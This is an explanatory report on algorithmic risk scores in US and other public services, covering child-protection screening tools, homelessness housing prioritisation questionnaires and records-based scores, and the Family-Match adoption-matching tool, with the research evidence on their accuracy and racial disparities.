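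The evidence on race is much weaker, because only 170 of the children were Black. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than a non-Black child with a similar score. With the score, the rates were about the same, but some of the groups in this comparison contained as few as 23 children. The score was also estimated to reduce gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by 50 to 80 percent, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which came from an error in how a statistical command handled the data. Allegheny County's 2023 summary marked the trial's reduction in hospitalization gaps as significant.

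*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomized trial, which tested a later stage of the process. The researchers gave supervisors in Northampton County scores for children in a trial of 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care or receive services when the supervisor had a score, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. It is harder to tell whether the additional placements were good for the children. Some of the drop in reports may simply follow from the placements, since a child in foster care is no longer in the home that people had been reporting.

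### The design choices the ACLU tested

In 2023, the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights questions, published *The Devil is in the Details*, which examines what would have happened if Allegheny County had built its tool differently. The county supplied records from 2010 to 2014, about 800 variables, the model's weights and three months of scores from early 2021. Most of the analysis covers the version then in use, a slight update of Version 2.

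One choice was to give the whole household a single score. The ACLU imagines a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18, and a report of harm to the youngest. If the screener saw only that child's score, the family would look low-risk. Under the county's rule, the 15-year-old's score, the highest of the three, applies to the whole family and puts it in the high-risk group. On the county's data, household scoring raised scores for families in general and put Black households at the top more often. The high-risk rule covered 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of others. Family size may explain some of this difference, since referrals involving Black children tend to list more children, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues.

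Another concern in the analysis was the use of jail, juvenile probation and behavioral health records, and of facts a parent can never change. According to HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, the behavioral health data could lead the tool to discriminate against disabled parents, because using county mental health services for a condition such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder could contribute to a higher score. HRDAG's summary gives no figure for how much more often the tool flags these parents. It also lists race among the model's inputs, which Rittenhouse and colleagues say is wrong. The MacArthur Foundation, which funded both groups, highlights their finding that the tool has no mechanism for amending past data.

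The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none by the time it published. The county responded to critics generally in its 2024 review, which concludes that the tool has reduced racial disparities and that many of the concerns about it do not appear justified. Dalton, the county's human services director, told StateScoop that although the data contain biases, the tools help workers make less biased decisions than "gut alone."

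That answer compares the tool with the screeners' earlier practice, while the ACLU compares it with other ways the county could have designed it. Both can be right, because the tool can flag Black households more often than others and still leave them better off than when staff relied on their own judgment. The county's evidence does not show why a 15-year-old's history should decide the response to a report about a 5-year-old, or whether a score for the reported child alone would be fairer and just as useful.

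### What workers do when they see a score

Agencies often defend these tools by pointing out that a person makes the decision. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) tested this with transcripts of 41 filmed caseworker meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. Randomly selected teams had access to a score, which the county told them to open only after they had discussed the report and reached an initial view.

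The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. When the score agreed with their view, they said so and moved on. When it fell in the middle of the range, they ignored it. One worker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number for me," and another called such scores useless. The screen also displayed the predicted chance of removal at each score, which could have helped the teams interpret a 12, but they discussed only the score.

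When a very high or low score contradicted the workers' judgment, they usually explained it away. They argued that the model gave too much weight to a family's past or to things like alcohol, or that it lacked facts they had. One team screened out a report despite a score of 19, because the worrying history was old and the agency had already investigated it. Such reasoning can be sound, because the model had no information about the allegation itself, so its score couldn't reflect that a child had just been hurt.

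But the workers often guessed how the model worked. They assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, although this model did not use them. Some admitted they had not read the training materials. In one study covered by Allegheny County's 2024 review, call screeners there also didn't know what data went into the score, and some reran the tool with slightly different details to work it out. A worker who tells a mother why her family scored 19 may therefore be wrong without knowing it.

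Eiermann and colleagues found no relationship between the scores and the teams' decisions, and only two cases in which a score changed the outcome, both times toward more scrutiny of a family. In one, a team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered some ambiguous cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to ask colleagues to look into a report of sexual abuse. The filming took place soon after the tool's launch, and the workers knew that researchers were watching, so their habits may have changed since.

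Screeners in Allegheny also showed signs of using their own judgment. When a glitch displayed some wrong scores during the tool's first year, their decisions were closer to the scores the tool should have shown than to the ones on the screen. But when workers use their own judgment, the outcome also depends on who handles the call. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior colleagues to send a report on for investigation, even at the same risk score.

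In Douglas County, the model was usually not to blame for a needless investigation, because the team had nearly always decided before looking at the score. In Allegheny, by contrast, the high-risk rule makes an investigation the default. Some screeners there told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. If a family faces a needless investigation under that rule, much of the responsibility lies with the county, rather than with the screener or the statistics, because the county chose the threshold and the default.

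An ordinary case file can't show whether the score caused a decision. If the file records only a score of 19 and a decision to investigate, staff might have made the same decision without the score. To find out, the agency would need to record what staff had decided before they saw the score and their reasons for any change.

### Why the studies disagree

Some studies appear to conflict because they make different comparisons. The ACLU cites Cheng and colleagues (2022), who found that Allegheny's screeners produced smaller racial disparities than they would have by following the tool strictly. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool reduced the racial disparities in screeners' decisions. These findings are compatible, though people sometimes quote them as opposites, because workers and the tool together can do better than either alone. Grimon and Mills reached a similar conclusion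 in Colorado. Allegheny never intended the tool to run without people, so the comparison with strict obedience is hypothetical, but it becomes relevant if managers make overrides harder.

Agencies also use the tools for different purposes. In Northampton, supervisors used the score to decide which cases needed closer attention, and placements of high-risk children rose. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied screening in a large western county where a technical limitation meant that teams could see scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. They compared morning and afternoon decisions using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. When teams could see the score, they investigated fewer low-risk families and sent more of them to a less intrusive form of assessment. Decisions about high-risk families did not change,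 and the effects were modest and faded with time. In Allegheny the main effect was on high-risk families, which makes sense because the county had set a default decision for high scores.

Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, studied models that agencies use during investigations in 121 counties across eight states. Confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1 percent after agencies adopted the models. The decrease was concentrated among Black and Hispanic children and among those at relatively low risk, with no significant change for white children. It could mean that families faced fewer mistaken findings or that investigators missed more abuse, and agency records alone can't show which.

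Whether the scores appear to help also depends on the outcome measured. Repeat reports fell in Northampton but not detectably in Colorado, even though hospital visits fell there. Reports depend on whether people such as teachers and neighbors decide to make them. In the Colorado trial, repeat reports from the police fell by 12.5 percent and those from educators rose by 7.6 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. Hospital records depend less on the agency's own decisions, but they miss any harm that doesn't bring a child to a hospital.

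Results also depend on the version of the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues sorted families by scores from Version 3, but screeners used Version 1 for most of the post-launch period they studied. The ACLU analyzed a version between the two. The county has also changed the rules attached to the scores several times, so a finding about one year's procedure may not hold for the next.

Many of the researchers have a stake in the results. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who built the Allegheny tool, still work with the county and disclose interests in a data analytics company. Vaithianathan's center also built the Colorado tool and handled the trial's random assignment, although Grimon and Mills did the analysis. The ACLU had campaigned against such tools before it analyzed one. These interests don't make the findings false, and a builder may know the data better than anyone else. But a county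 deciding whether to adopt a model should give extra weight to results that someone without a stake has reproduced from the same records.

### Tools that agencies dropped

Agencies in Illinois, California, Oregon and Japan have abandoned scoring tools or plans for them. Each agency made the decision itself, and no court or regulator appears to have forced it.

In 2017, the director of Illinois's child welfare department dropped Rapid Safety Feedback because it predicted too little. The tool, from the Florida nonprofit Eckerd Connects and a technology company, was meant to identify children at risk of death or serious injury. The Chicago Tribune reported in December 2017 that it had given more than 4,100 children a 90 percent or greater chance of such harm, but had given no warning about some children who died. The tool's wider record is mixed. Haim and Vaithianathan cite research on several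 counties in one state, where investigations of poorer families rose in some counties and disparities fell in others.

Researchers at the University of Southern California began developing a prototype of a predictive model for California in 2016 and compared it with the checklist that workers already used. Of the 7 percent of children whom the model ranked as riskiest, 74.9 percent later entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group that the checklist ranked highest. The state's Department of Social Services still abandoned the model, partly because of worries about racial equity, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. Los Angeles County, however, uses its own model.

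Oregon's Department of Human Services stopped using its screening tool in 2022 after people raised concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families. The Associated Press reported that hotline staff would switch to Structured Decision Making, the checklist system. The switch did not necessarily remove the disparity, because workers use their own judgment to fill in a checklist. According to Allegheny County's review, agencies rarely test these checklists on local cases. In December 2025, StateScoop still listed Oregon among the places that had adopted predictive models, without saying which tool it meant.

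In England, the research center What Works for Children's Social Care built 32 models with data from four local authorities to predict outcomes such as a child's case becoming more serious, and tested them before any went into use. It reported in 2020 that none had reached the standard its researchers set in advance. On average, about six in ten of the children whom the models flagged did not go on to have the predicted outcome, and the models missed about four in five of those who did. In Allegheny's test data, just over half of the flags were wrong and the high-risk rule missed a little under half of the removals, although the two sets of models predicted different events. The English findings were advisory, so local authorities could still buy or build their own models.

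Japan's Children and Families Agency postponed the launch of a national tool to help officials decide whether to take a child into temporary protective custody, after spending about 1 billion yen on it. The Yomiuri Shimbun reported in March 2025 that staff had tried the tool on 100 past cases and found its assessment questionable in 62. This figure measures how often the tool's output conflicted with the judgment of experienced staff, not how often it was wrong about what later happened to a child, although press accounts described it as an error rate of about 60 percent. The newspaper linked the failures to missing information, such as how badly a child was injured.

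## How do scoring tools decide who gets housing help?

For about a decade, Los Angeles ranked homeless adults for permanent housing with a questionnaire that was barely better than chance at identifying who would come to harm. It also tended to give Black and Latino people lower scores than white people who later came to similar harm. Los Angeles has since rewritten the questions and the scoring, while Allegheny County replaced most of its interviews with scores computed from county records. In tests on past data, both new tools scored racial groups more evenly. But after Allegheny's switch, white clients still got into housing programs more often than Black clients.

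### Why each area keeps a ranked list

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required coordinated entry as a condition of its homelessness funding since 2012, according to the CESTTRR team's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement*, the 2023 final report of a Los Angeles research project. According to the same report, HUD requires the roughly 400 local networks of agencies it funds to put the most vulnerable people first. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) write in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* that, under a 2017 notice, HUD expects the coordinated entry assessment to score each client's vulnerability.

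Federal and state programs also typically require landlords to fill units reserved for homeless people through the county's list, according to the Non-Profit Housing Association of Northern California (2026). A charity that builds such apartments with public money therefore can't simply choose its own tenants. Some help is not assigned through the list. For example, matching guidance from the Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System exempts a federal housing program for veterans and a county pool of rent subsidies.

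HUD left the choice of tool to each area. Many chose the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire from the consulting firm OrgCode and the nonprofit Community Solutions. By 2015 more than a quarter of the local networks reported using it. OrgCode meant it to replace older ways of allocating housing, such as first come, first served, luck, and rewards for good behavior.

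### How answers become points

The VI-SPDAT for single adults has 35 multiple-choice questions about where a person sleeps, how long they have been homeless, their hospital visits, arrests, debts, health, drug use and experience of violence. The Greater Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System (2018) told interviewers to allow 20 to 30 minutes for its survey. Former clients in Allegheny County described a 45-minute interview.

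The answers add up to as many as 17 points. On version 2 of the form, questions come in groups, and one worrying answer usually adds the group's single point. A person who reports physical illness, mental illness and substance use gets a point for each and another for having all three. A score of 8 or more indicates permanent supportive housing, which combines a long-term rent subsidy with services. A score from 4 to 7 indicates rapid rehousing, which subsidizes rent for a limited time.

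Two invented applicants, Ray and Tom, are in identical circumstances. Each sleeps in a car, has been homeless for over a year, went to the emergency room five times in six months and was beaten up on the street. Each gets four points for these facts. Each also has heart disease and has lost an apartment because of drinking and another because of mental illness. Ray has known his interviewer for months and mentions all three problems. He gets a point for each, plus the extra point, and reaches 8. Tom met his interviewer ten minutes ago and mentions only his heart disease. He gets 5 points, which puts him below the threshold for supportive housing and behind Ray in the ranking.

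Tom has reasons to be careful with his answers. They go into a database that many agencies share, and he may fear losing a place if he admits to drinking. The script in Santa Clara County's *Vulnerability Index* form has the interviewer warn people that dishonest answers could keep them out of a program, which may not reassure someone who already distrusts the agency. A provider in Los Angeles told the CESTTRR team that people who have just moved into a shelter may still be in shock and leave out details without realizing it.

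Ray may also have had help. Another Los Angeles provider said that when the agency was discussing "helping a client increase their housing score," they would talk to the client a week or two before the assessment so that the client could prepare answers. This isn't dishonest, but it means the score partly measures whether someone has a caseworker who knows how the system works.

### Bias in the Los Angeles scores

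In 2023 The Markup analyzed Los Angeles's scores and found that the system had rated Black people as significantly less vulnerable than white people year after year. The gap was wider on the version for people under 25. Black people make up about 9 percent of the county's residents but about 30 percent of its homeless people.

A gap in average scores doesn't prove bias by itself, so the CESTTRR team, led by researchers at the University of Southern California and the University of California, Los Angeles, checked what happened to people after their interviews by linking 71,747 assessments from 2015 to 2018 to county agency records. As a proxy, they used whether a person had an "adverse event" within two years: an emergency or inpatient visit to a county hospital, a psychiatric crisis stay, a jail booking or probation, a diagnosis of a substance use disorder, or a death recorded by the medical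 examiner.

In pairs where one person had an adverse event and the other did not, the VI-SPDAT gave the first person the higher score only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Among people who had an adverse event, it understated risk by 5.9 percentage points more for Black clients than for white clients, and by 3.2 points more for Latino clients. This is stronger evidence of bias than the gap in average scores, because it compares only people who came to harm. But the comparison relies on public records, which miss people who suffer without going to a county hospital or jail.

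The effect on who got housing is less clear. The Markup reported that lower scores made Black people less likely to get permanent subsidized housing. But the CESTTRR team found that Black people made up 51 percent of those who received permanent supportive housing between 2016 and late 2018, a larger share than they made up of people scoring above any threshold the team tested. Staff were evidently also using other information, and 14 percent of the people placed had no VI-SPDAT score. Black applicants might still have received more of the housing under a fairer questionnaire.

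OrgCode itself told communities in December 2020 to phase out the VI-SPDAT, but Los Angeles kept using it. After The Markup's investigation, the city council voted unanimously to ask the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), the joint city and county agency that ran the system, for a reform plan by April 2023. The Markup reported that LAHSA had not delivered one a year after the investigation, but had given the score less weight. Anyone with 8 or more points could now get priority depending on other factors, whereas the highest scorers had previously gone first.

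### Rewriting the questions

The CESTTRR team worked with a 20-member advisory board, most of whom had been homeless. The board voted on possible wordings and tried them out in role-plays. The old form asked about medications that people "don't take the way the doctor prescribed" or sell. The new one asks whether they choose to sell medication to help support themselves, and says they won't be punished for answering yes. Keeping that promise depends on the rules about who can open the database.

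The researchers' statistical method had cut the 35 questions to nine. Board members and officials thought nine was too few, so they restored others they considered important, bringing the total to 19. This hardly changed the accuracy. The points are no longer nearly equal. Someone police detained for more than 24 hours in the past six months gets five points, someone who has gone more than three months without stable housing gets three, and a trip to the emergency room adds one. The heavy weight on detention is less surprising because jail bookings are one of the events the score predicts, but it also means that how heavily police patrol an encampment can affect which of its residents get housed.

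The new scoring is an improvement, but it is still a weak tool. It ranked a person who came to harm above one who didn't 64 percent of the time when tuned only for accuracy. Adjusting it for fairness lowered that to 60 percent and narrowed the gaps with white clients to 0.7 points for Black clients and 0.2 points for Latino clients. Of the people in the top tenth of scores, 57 percent went on to have an adverse event, compared with 49 percent under the old scoring.

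The gains in accuracy and fairness were calculated from answers to the old questions. The pilot of the new wording, with 18 case managers and 49 clients, measured whether people were comfortable with it but did not test whether it predicted harm better. Nearly all the clients were comfortable, and of the 30 who remembered taking the VI-SPDAT, 55 percent preferred the new version. The team expected people to disclose more with the new wording and therefore score higher. If so, the recommended threshold of 17 points could give priority to more than the intended 5 percent or so of people. The researchers also warned that the gains shrink at lower thresholds.

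Some clients did not understand what the old interview was for. One, who went through it on first arriving at a program, said, "I don't think I was aware that it was an assessment." Clients asked for more explanation of the tool's purpose, what help was available and what would happen next. The team's recommendations for interviewers cover privacy, trust, breaks after painful questions and waiting until after the first meeting to do the assessment. They do not include telling people their score or how to dispute it.

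A vulnerability score indicates who is in most danger, but not who would do best with which kind of help. As a proof of concept, the researchers also tested an optimization program that recommended a waiting list for each person, such as the one for rapid rehousing or one of two for supportive housing. It chose the combination expected to keep the most people from returning to shelters or the street within two years, given the housing available. On past data, this raised the estimated share who stayed out of homelessness by at least 1.9 percentage points. Adding a rule that nonwhite people receive help, or do well, at least as often as white people reduced that gain by no more than 0.01 points. The estimates depend on predicting how people would have fared with help they never received, and the project did not use the method to place anyone.

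### What Los Angeles uses now

In January 2026 Los Angeles County opened a department to take over most of LAHSA's work, after audits found problems with the agency's spending and oversight. "The buck is going to stop with us," County Supervisor Kathryn Barger said in LAist's *LA County launches new homelessness department*. On July 1 the department took direct charge of all county money for homeless programs and hundreds of work orders with service providers, according to its announcement, *LA County Successfully Completes Transition of County Funded Homeless Services Contracts* (2026).

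The county now uses the 19-question form for adults under the name Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool, or LA HAT. The Los Angeles County Department of Homeless Services and Housing's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026), a flyer for April training sessions, describes it as the replacement for the VI-SPDAT. The flyer covers only adults and gives no cutoff score. The CESTTRR team had recommended separate projects to build tools for families and for young people, the group in which The Markup had found the widest racial gaps.

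According to the flyer, the results can help connect a person to "the right type of housing." The CESTTRR team had insisted that the score can't do this, because it ranks people by danger and doesn't show which program would suit them. Staff who read a high score as a recommendation for a particular kind of housing would be using the tool for something its designers never tested.

### Scoring people from their records

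In August 2020, Allegheny County replaced the VI-SPDAT with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which needs no interview. The new tool uses the same county data warehouse as the child-protection score, and Rhema Vaithianathan led the development of both. Because the tools share data, a jail record that may make a parent more likely to be investigated can also make that parent more likely to get an apartment.

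Cheng and colleagues explain that the tool combines three predictive risk models. Each estimates the chance of one event in the next 12 months: a jail stay, a Medicaid-funded hospital stay for mental health or substance use, or at least four Medicaid-funded emergency room visits. The models use records from child welfare, courts, jail, health care, homeless services and subsidized housing, along with age, gender and neighborhood data, but not race. Each model produces a score from 1 to 20. The software groups the three scores into bands, adds them up and converts the total to a final score from 1 to 10.

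Some people have too little history in the county for this to work. Staff must interview anyone who has recently arrived, has not lived there consistently or has too thin a record. They must also interview anyone fleeing domestic violence, who may have been unable to use services. The interview uses the VI-SPDAT questions that best predict the same three events. If the two scores differ, the higher one counts.

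Cheng and colleagues studied 6,542 assessments of single Black and white adults from January 2018 to March 2022. Under the VI-SPDAT, white clients averaged 8.4 points and Black clients 7.5. Under the tool that replaced it, white clients averaged 6.6 and Black clients 7.1. Enrollment in housing programs also matched the new scores more closely, but the racial gap in enrollment did not close. The share of assessments that led to enrollment rose from 17.6 to 23.3 percent for white clients and from 14.5 to 19.5 percent for Black clients.

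Much of the remaining gap in enrollment was among people whom staff had interviewed. Of these, 30 percent of white clients and 15.4 percent of Black clients enrolled. When only the records-based score was used, the two groups enrolled at similar rates. White clients were also about twice as likely to get an interview, mainly because the county had less data on them. The higher of the interview and records-based scores counts, so an interview gives clients a second chance that people with long county records seldom get.

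But only 399 assessments included an interview, and white clients were also more often chronically homeless or disabled, which affects eligibility for some programs. Once the researchers accounted for these factors, the gap among people with interviews was no longer statistically significant. The switch also coincided with the pandemic, when the county was moving people into housing faster. Enrolling in a program doesn't guarantee an apartment, so the study can't show who was eventually housed. Vaithianathan co-wrote the study.

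Scoring people without asking them has clear advantages. Nobody has to describe an assault to a stranger, and Tom's drinking counts whether or not he trusts the interviewer, provided a clinic or court has recorded it. Records can also predict much better than interviews. The CESTTRR team built an experimental model with about 100 facts, many from county records, and it ranked people correctly 83 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the 19 questions. Part of that advantage is circular, since the model used past contact with hospitals and jails to predict future contact with them. If a sick man avoided both, the model would rate him as low risk, and researchers checking its accuracy would count that rating as correct.

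An applicant who is scored from records instead of an interview loses the chance to explain his situation. He can't tell anyone that he got a diagnosis last week or that he stays away from the emergency room because of an old debt. He would know what he had said in an interview, but he has no reason to suspect it if a clerk has put someone else's hospital stays in his file or left out his own. His caseworker can do little to help, because Allegheny's eligibility rules leave staff little room to move people up or down the list. Clients also drop off the list if staff can't reach them for 45 days and they are not in a shelter or outreach program.

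### Child-protection files and 100 vouchers

In New York, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS) uses its child-protection case files to help decide which families to consider for housing vouchers. The city has set aside 100 vouchers for families in ACS "prevention services," which aim to keep children out of foster care. Since April 2023, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, a model has estimated for each child in these services how likely the family is to apply and qualify for a homeless shelter within 12 months. This model is separate from the one used to pick investigations for review. ACS gets a ranked list each month, which is one of several ways it identifies families for this help. A service provider then meets with the family to assess its housing needs, and any voucher offer depends on what the provider finds.

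The model uses only ACS records, including past investigations and time in foster care. It has no direct information about rent, income or eviction notices. If someone calls a hotline because they fear for a child, that call can affect the family's place on a list for housing years later. Suppose two mothers in prevention services are both three months behind on rent. If past investigations are associated with shelter applications, a mother whose ex-partner falsely reported her twice out of spite could rank above one whom nobody has reported. The false reports would help her, but they wouldn't show which mother is closer to losing her home.

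Reusing the files is cheap, and it can find a family that would not have thought to ask for a voucher. But it also ties housing help to contact with an agency that can remove children, so a mother who avoids ACS for that reason can't get one of these 100 vouchers. The training data are also aging. They cover services that began between 2014 and 2020, and ACS did not update this model when it retrained its investigation model in 2025.

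### Reaching people before they lose their homes

Prevention programs try to pay overdue rent before anyone becomes homeless. Targeting is difficult because most people who seem at high risk keep their housing anyway, so money can easily go to households that would have managed without it. Programs also need to predict whose homelessness a payment would prevent, which is different from predicting who will become homeless.

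In *Serving Highest Needs*, Klingmann and Gross (2026) analyzed 54,769 applications to six programs in the San Francisco Bay Area between May 2021 and July 2025. Applicants fill in an online form with 14 to 20 scored questions about topics such as disability or living without a lease. Those whose scores reach the local threshold get priority, as does anyone who has been homeless in the past two years. About 61 percent of applicants got priority, and 54 percent of those had received money by March 2026.

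Each program sets its threshold according to its budget. When San Francisco raised its threshold from 8 points to 10 in September 2023, the share of applicants who got priority fell from 73 to 60 percent. A family with 9 points and no recent homelessness would have qualified in August but not in October. Programs also ask different questions. San Francisco gives points to people who report pressure to move out, while other programs require an overdue rent notice or an eviction case.

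Two-thirds of Black applicants got priority, compared with 49 percent of Asian applicants. Klingmann and Gross caution that this difference doesn't prove bias in either direction, since recent homelessness and other scored factors are more common in some groups. They also found that people aged 62 and over head 30 percent of the area's poorest, most rent-burdened households but made up only 15 percent of applicants, and a scoring rule can't help people who never apply. The 96 priority applicants with the highest scores were somewhat less likely than others to get paid, perhaps because they were harder to reach or had already lost their homes.

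This analysis describes who got the money. A second phase will estimate whether it kept them housed. All Home, the nonprofit that led the design of the program model, is paying for the research. A randomized trial in nearby Santa Clara County found that temporary financial help reduces homelessness. That finding supports the payments, but it doesn't show that using a particular score gets them to the right people.

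Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit uses a predictive model to select people from county health and social service records. Staff then contact them to offer help, rather than waiting for them to apply. Earlier research by the California Policy Lab, where Klingmann and Gross work, found that this kind of outreach is very difficult. Results from a randomized trial of the unit were due in 2026, but none appear to be public as of early December.

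### Getting onto the list in San Francisco

San Francisco is redesigning its coordinated entry system, and much of the work concerns what happens before people are scored. In a presentation, the San Francisco Department of Homelessness and Supportive Housing (2025) proposed drop-in centers where people could get basic help as well as an assessment, and common training for interviewers. In a later presentation, the department (2026) described teams that visit temporary shelters to make sure adults there have been assessed and have applied for benefits.

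San Francisco has reason to look beyond the questionnaire. The *Equity Addendum* (2025) from its Department of Homelessness and Supportive Housing found differences between groups at every step, from assessments to referrals to moving in, and lower access to prevention services for Black families. Klingmann and Gross, by contrast, found that 34 percent of the city's prevention applicants were Black, compared with 11 percent of the heads of its poorest, most rent-burdened renter households. Both findings may be true, because a group can be overrepresented among applicants compared with poor renters and still get less help than its share of the homeless population would suggest.

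### Can any ranking be fair when there is too little housing?

When OrgCode withdrew the VI-SPDAT, it argued that debates about the questionnaire distracted from the goal of housing people. The Los Angeles figures support this. More than 60 percent of the people assessed there scored high enough for priority, but only 8 percent got permanent supportive housing within a year, so most of them would have gone without it however they were ranked.

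Somebody has to choose who gets the few available apartments, and without a stated rule the choice depends on luck, persistence or a caseworker's sympathies. This common defense of scoring tools supports having a rule more strongly than it supports using a long, intrusive questionnaire. The VI-SPDAT was so close to a coin toss that a lottery among eligible people would have been nearly as good at finding those in danger. A lottery would also have given every racial group the same odds and spared people questions about their worst experiences. A score should predict well enough to justify the questions people must answer, and Los Angeles has not yet shown that its new one does.

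Ranking can also leave scarce housing empty. In a July motion before the Los Angeles City Council (2025), council member John Lee complained that units often sat vacant while people with high scores waited for paperwork and people with lower scores were ready to move in. He also objected that the city had no direct say in who got the apartments it paid for. He asked for evidence on whether a recent cut in the threshold had filled units faster. Moving people who have their documents to the front of the line, as LAHSA had already begun to do, would probably fill apartments sooner, but it would also favor people like Ray, who have a caseworker to help them get an ID.

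## What changes when a faith-based organization provides the tool or the service?

In some states a religious children's home can operate without a state license, and a religious foster agency can turn away applicants who don't share its beliefs. Secular contractors usually can't do either. The software raises mostly the same problems whoever supplies it, such as a formula that outsiders can't inspect and results that the vendor measures itself. The main documented case is Family-Match, an adoption-matching tool from a nonprofit whose founder began in anti-abortion circles. Otherwise, little is publicly documented about religious groups' use of such tools.

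### How Family-Match pairs children and families

Family-Match belongs to Adoption-Share, a nonprofit in Brunswick, Georgia. Its founder, the former social worker Thea Ramirez, started out with a website that connected would-be adoptive parents with mothers who were giving up their babies. She marketed the website to anti-abortion counseling centers, according to *Does an AI tool help boost adoptions?*, a 2023 summary of an investigation by the AP reporters Ho and Burke. Ramirez told them that Family-Match has no association with that earlier program. She recruited Gian Gonzaga, who had managed matching algorithms at the dating site eharmony, to design the new tool. He worked on it with his wife, Heather Setrakian, also formerly of eharmony, and later joined Adoption-Share's board. Eharmony says it had no involvement.

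It is debatable whether Adoption-Share is a faith-based organization. The Family-Match website lists faith-based organizations among its partners, along with public agencies, advocacy groups and donors. Ho and Burke trace the founder's religious and anti-abortion roots but do not report that the score favors families of any faith. The case is therefore better evidence about private charities that supply tools to the state than about religious belief built into software.

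A family that wants to adopt creates a free profile. According to *State Now Using ‘Family-Match’ to Help with Adoptions* (Velasquez, 2025), an announcement from Nevada's child welfare agency, the profile describes the household, any parenting experience, and the age, gender and level of special needs the family would accept in a child. Workers enter the children's profiles. Families and caseworkers also fill in longer assessments of traits that, according to slides from Adoption-Share (2022), research has linked to success as a parent. The software stores the answers and computes a "relational fit score" for every possible pairing of a child and a family. A recruiter then uses the results to decide which families to approach.

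The slides, hosted by the National Governors Association, describe the score's inputs and outputs. To check the score, an official would also need to know how much each answer counts and how often high-scoring pairs stayed together. Adoption-Share calls the assessments and the matching system proprietary. If a couple ranks below another for a 12-year-old boy, a caseworker may be able to compare the two families' answers without knowing which answer led to the lower rank.

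The answers go into what Adoption-Share calls the Family-Match data warehouse. They can include a child's disabilities and behavior, and a couple's account of their own home. The vendor's contract with each agency determines who owns this information, whether the vendor can use it to improve its product, and what happens to it if the agency leaves. A family that signs up on the vendor's website may never see that contract.

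### Pilots in four states

Ho and Burke found that Virginia and Georgia each dropped Family-Match after trials that produced only one or two adoptions a year. Tennessee ended its pilot before launch because of technical problems. Social workers in Florida, Georgia and Virginia told the reporters that the tool wasn't useful and often led them to families who were unwilling to take the child. Ramirez declined an interview but replied by email that the tool was valuable to "users actively using it" for recruitment and matching.

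She has a fair point about the pilots. A matching tool can do little if few families have signed up or caseworkers rarely open it, and a count of adoptions doesn't show whether the problem was low use or a bad score. But getting enough families and workers to use the tool is part of what a state pays for, and when a family declines, the caseworker has spent time on a call and the child waits longer.

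Florida agencies reported a better experience, saying Family-Match gave them access to a broader pool of prospective parents, which matters in a state where many private agencies share the work. Family-Match (2022) counted 700 matches, 400 placements and 310 adoptions there in less than four years of use. Those totals don't show how many of the children would have found a family without the tool.

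Money from donors helped the tool spread. The Selfless Love Foundation, a Florida charity, paid for Florida agencies to use it until October 2022. A year later the state took over with a $350,000 contract. Florida's health department also hired Adoption-Share in 2023 to build an algorithm for children with the most severe medical needs. Some of these children may never live independently, and Bonni Goodwin, a child welfare researcher at the University of Oklahoma, told AP that a poor match is more dangerous for them because "the child can't just leave."

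Within months of Georgia quitting the tool, Ramirez met with a member of the governor's staff and asked legislators for $250,000 to expand it statewide. Georgia signed a new agreement in July 2023, and a state official said that Adoption-Share was providing the tool for free. An agency that gets a tool for free risks less money if the results are weak, but it also has no payment to withhold if they stay weak.

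### What the Florida evidence supports

The most careful evidence in the tool's favor comes from *Search and Matching for Adoption from Foster Care* (Dierks, Olberg and colleagues, 2021, since updated), which compares two ways to find a family for a child after a judge has ended the birth parents' rights. Usually the agency emails an announcement about the child to all approved families and waits for replies. A young child can attract hundreds of replies, and the agency may have to consider every one, while other children attract almost none. The alternative is for the caseworker to pick families and contact them one at a time.

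Suppose three families would take a certain girl, and each has a 50 percent chance of proving suitable when investigated. Under the announcement system, the caseworker investigates all three. If she instead starts with the most promising family and stops when she finds a suitable one, she investigates 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 families on average. The girl's chance of finding a family in that round is 7 in 8 either way. The third-choice family also benefits, because the caseworker no longer investigates it when one of the first two is suitable.

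Dierks and colleagues express this saving in a formula. Let *v* be the value of a match to the child, *p* the chance that a family is suitable, *κ* the cost of an investigation, and *β* the chance that no family the child prefers has worked out. An available family adds *βpv* − *κ* to the child's expected benefit under announcements, and *β*(*pv* − *κ*) when the caseworker contacts families in turn. The agency investigates every available family under announcements, but when the caseworker contacts families in turn, it investigates a family only if no family the child prefers has worked out.

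Not everyone gains, because families adapt. A couple who no longer waste months on failed applications can hold out for a younger child, and an older one may lose a family that would have accepted him. In the model, caseworker-driven search makes every child better off if families are impatient enough. Switching from caseworker-driven search to announcements can never help someone without hurting someone else, but switching the other way can. These results don't depend on a compatibility score, and a caseworker who knew the local families well could avoid the same failed applications with a spreadsheet.

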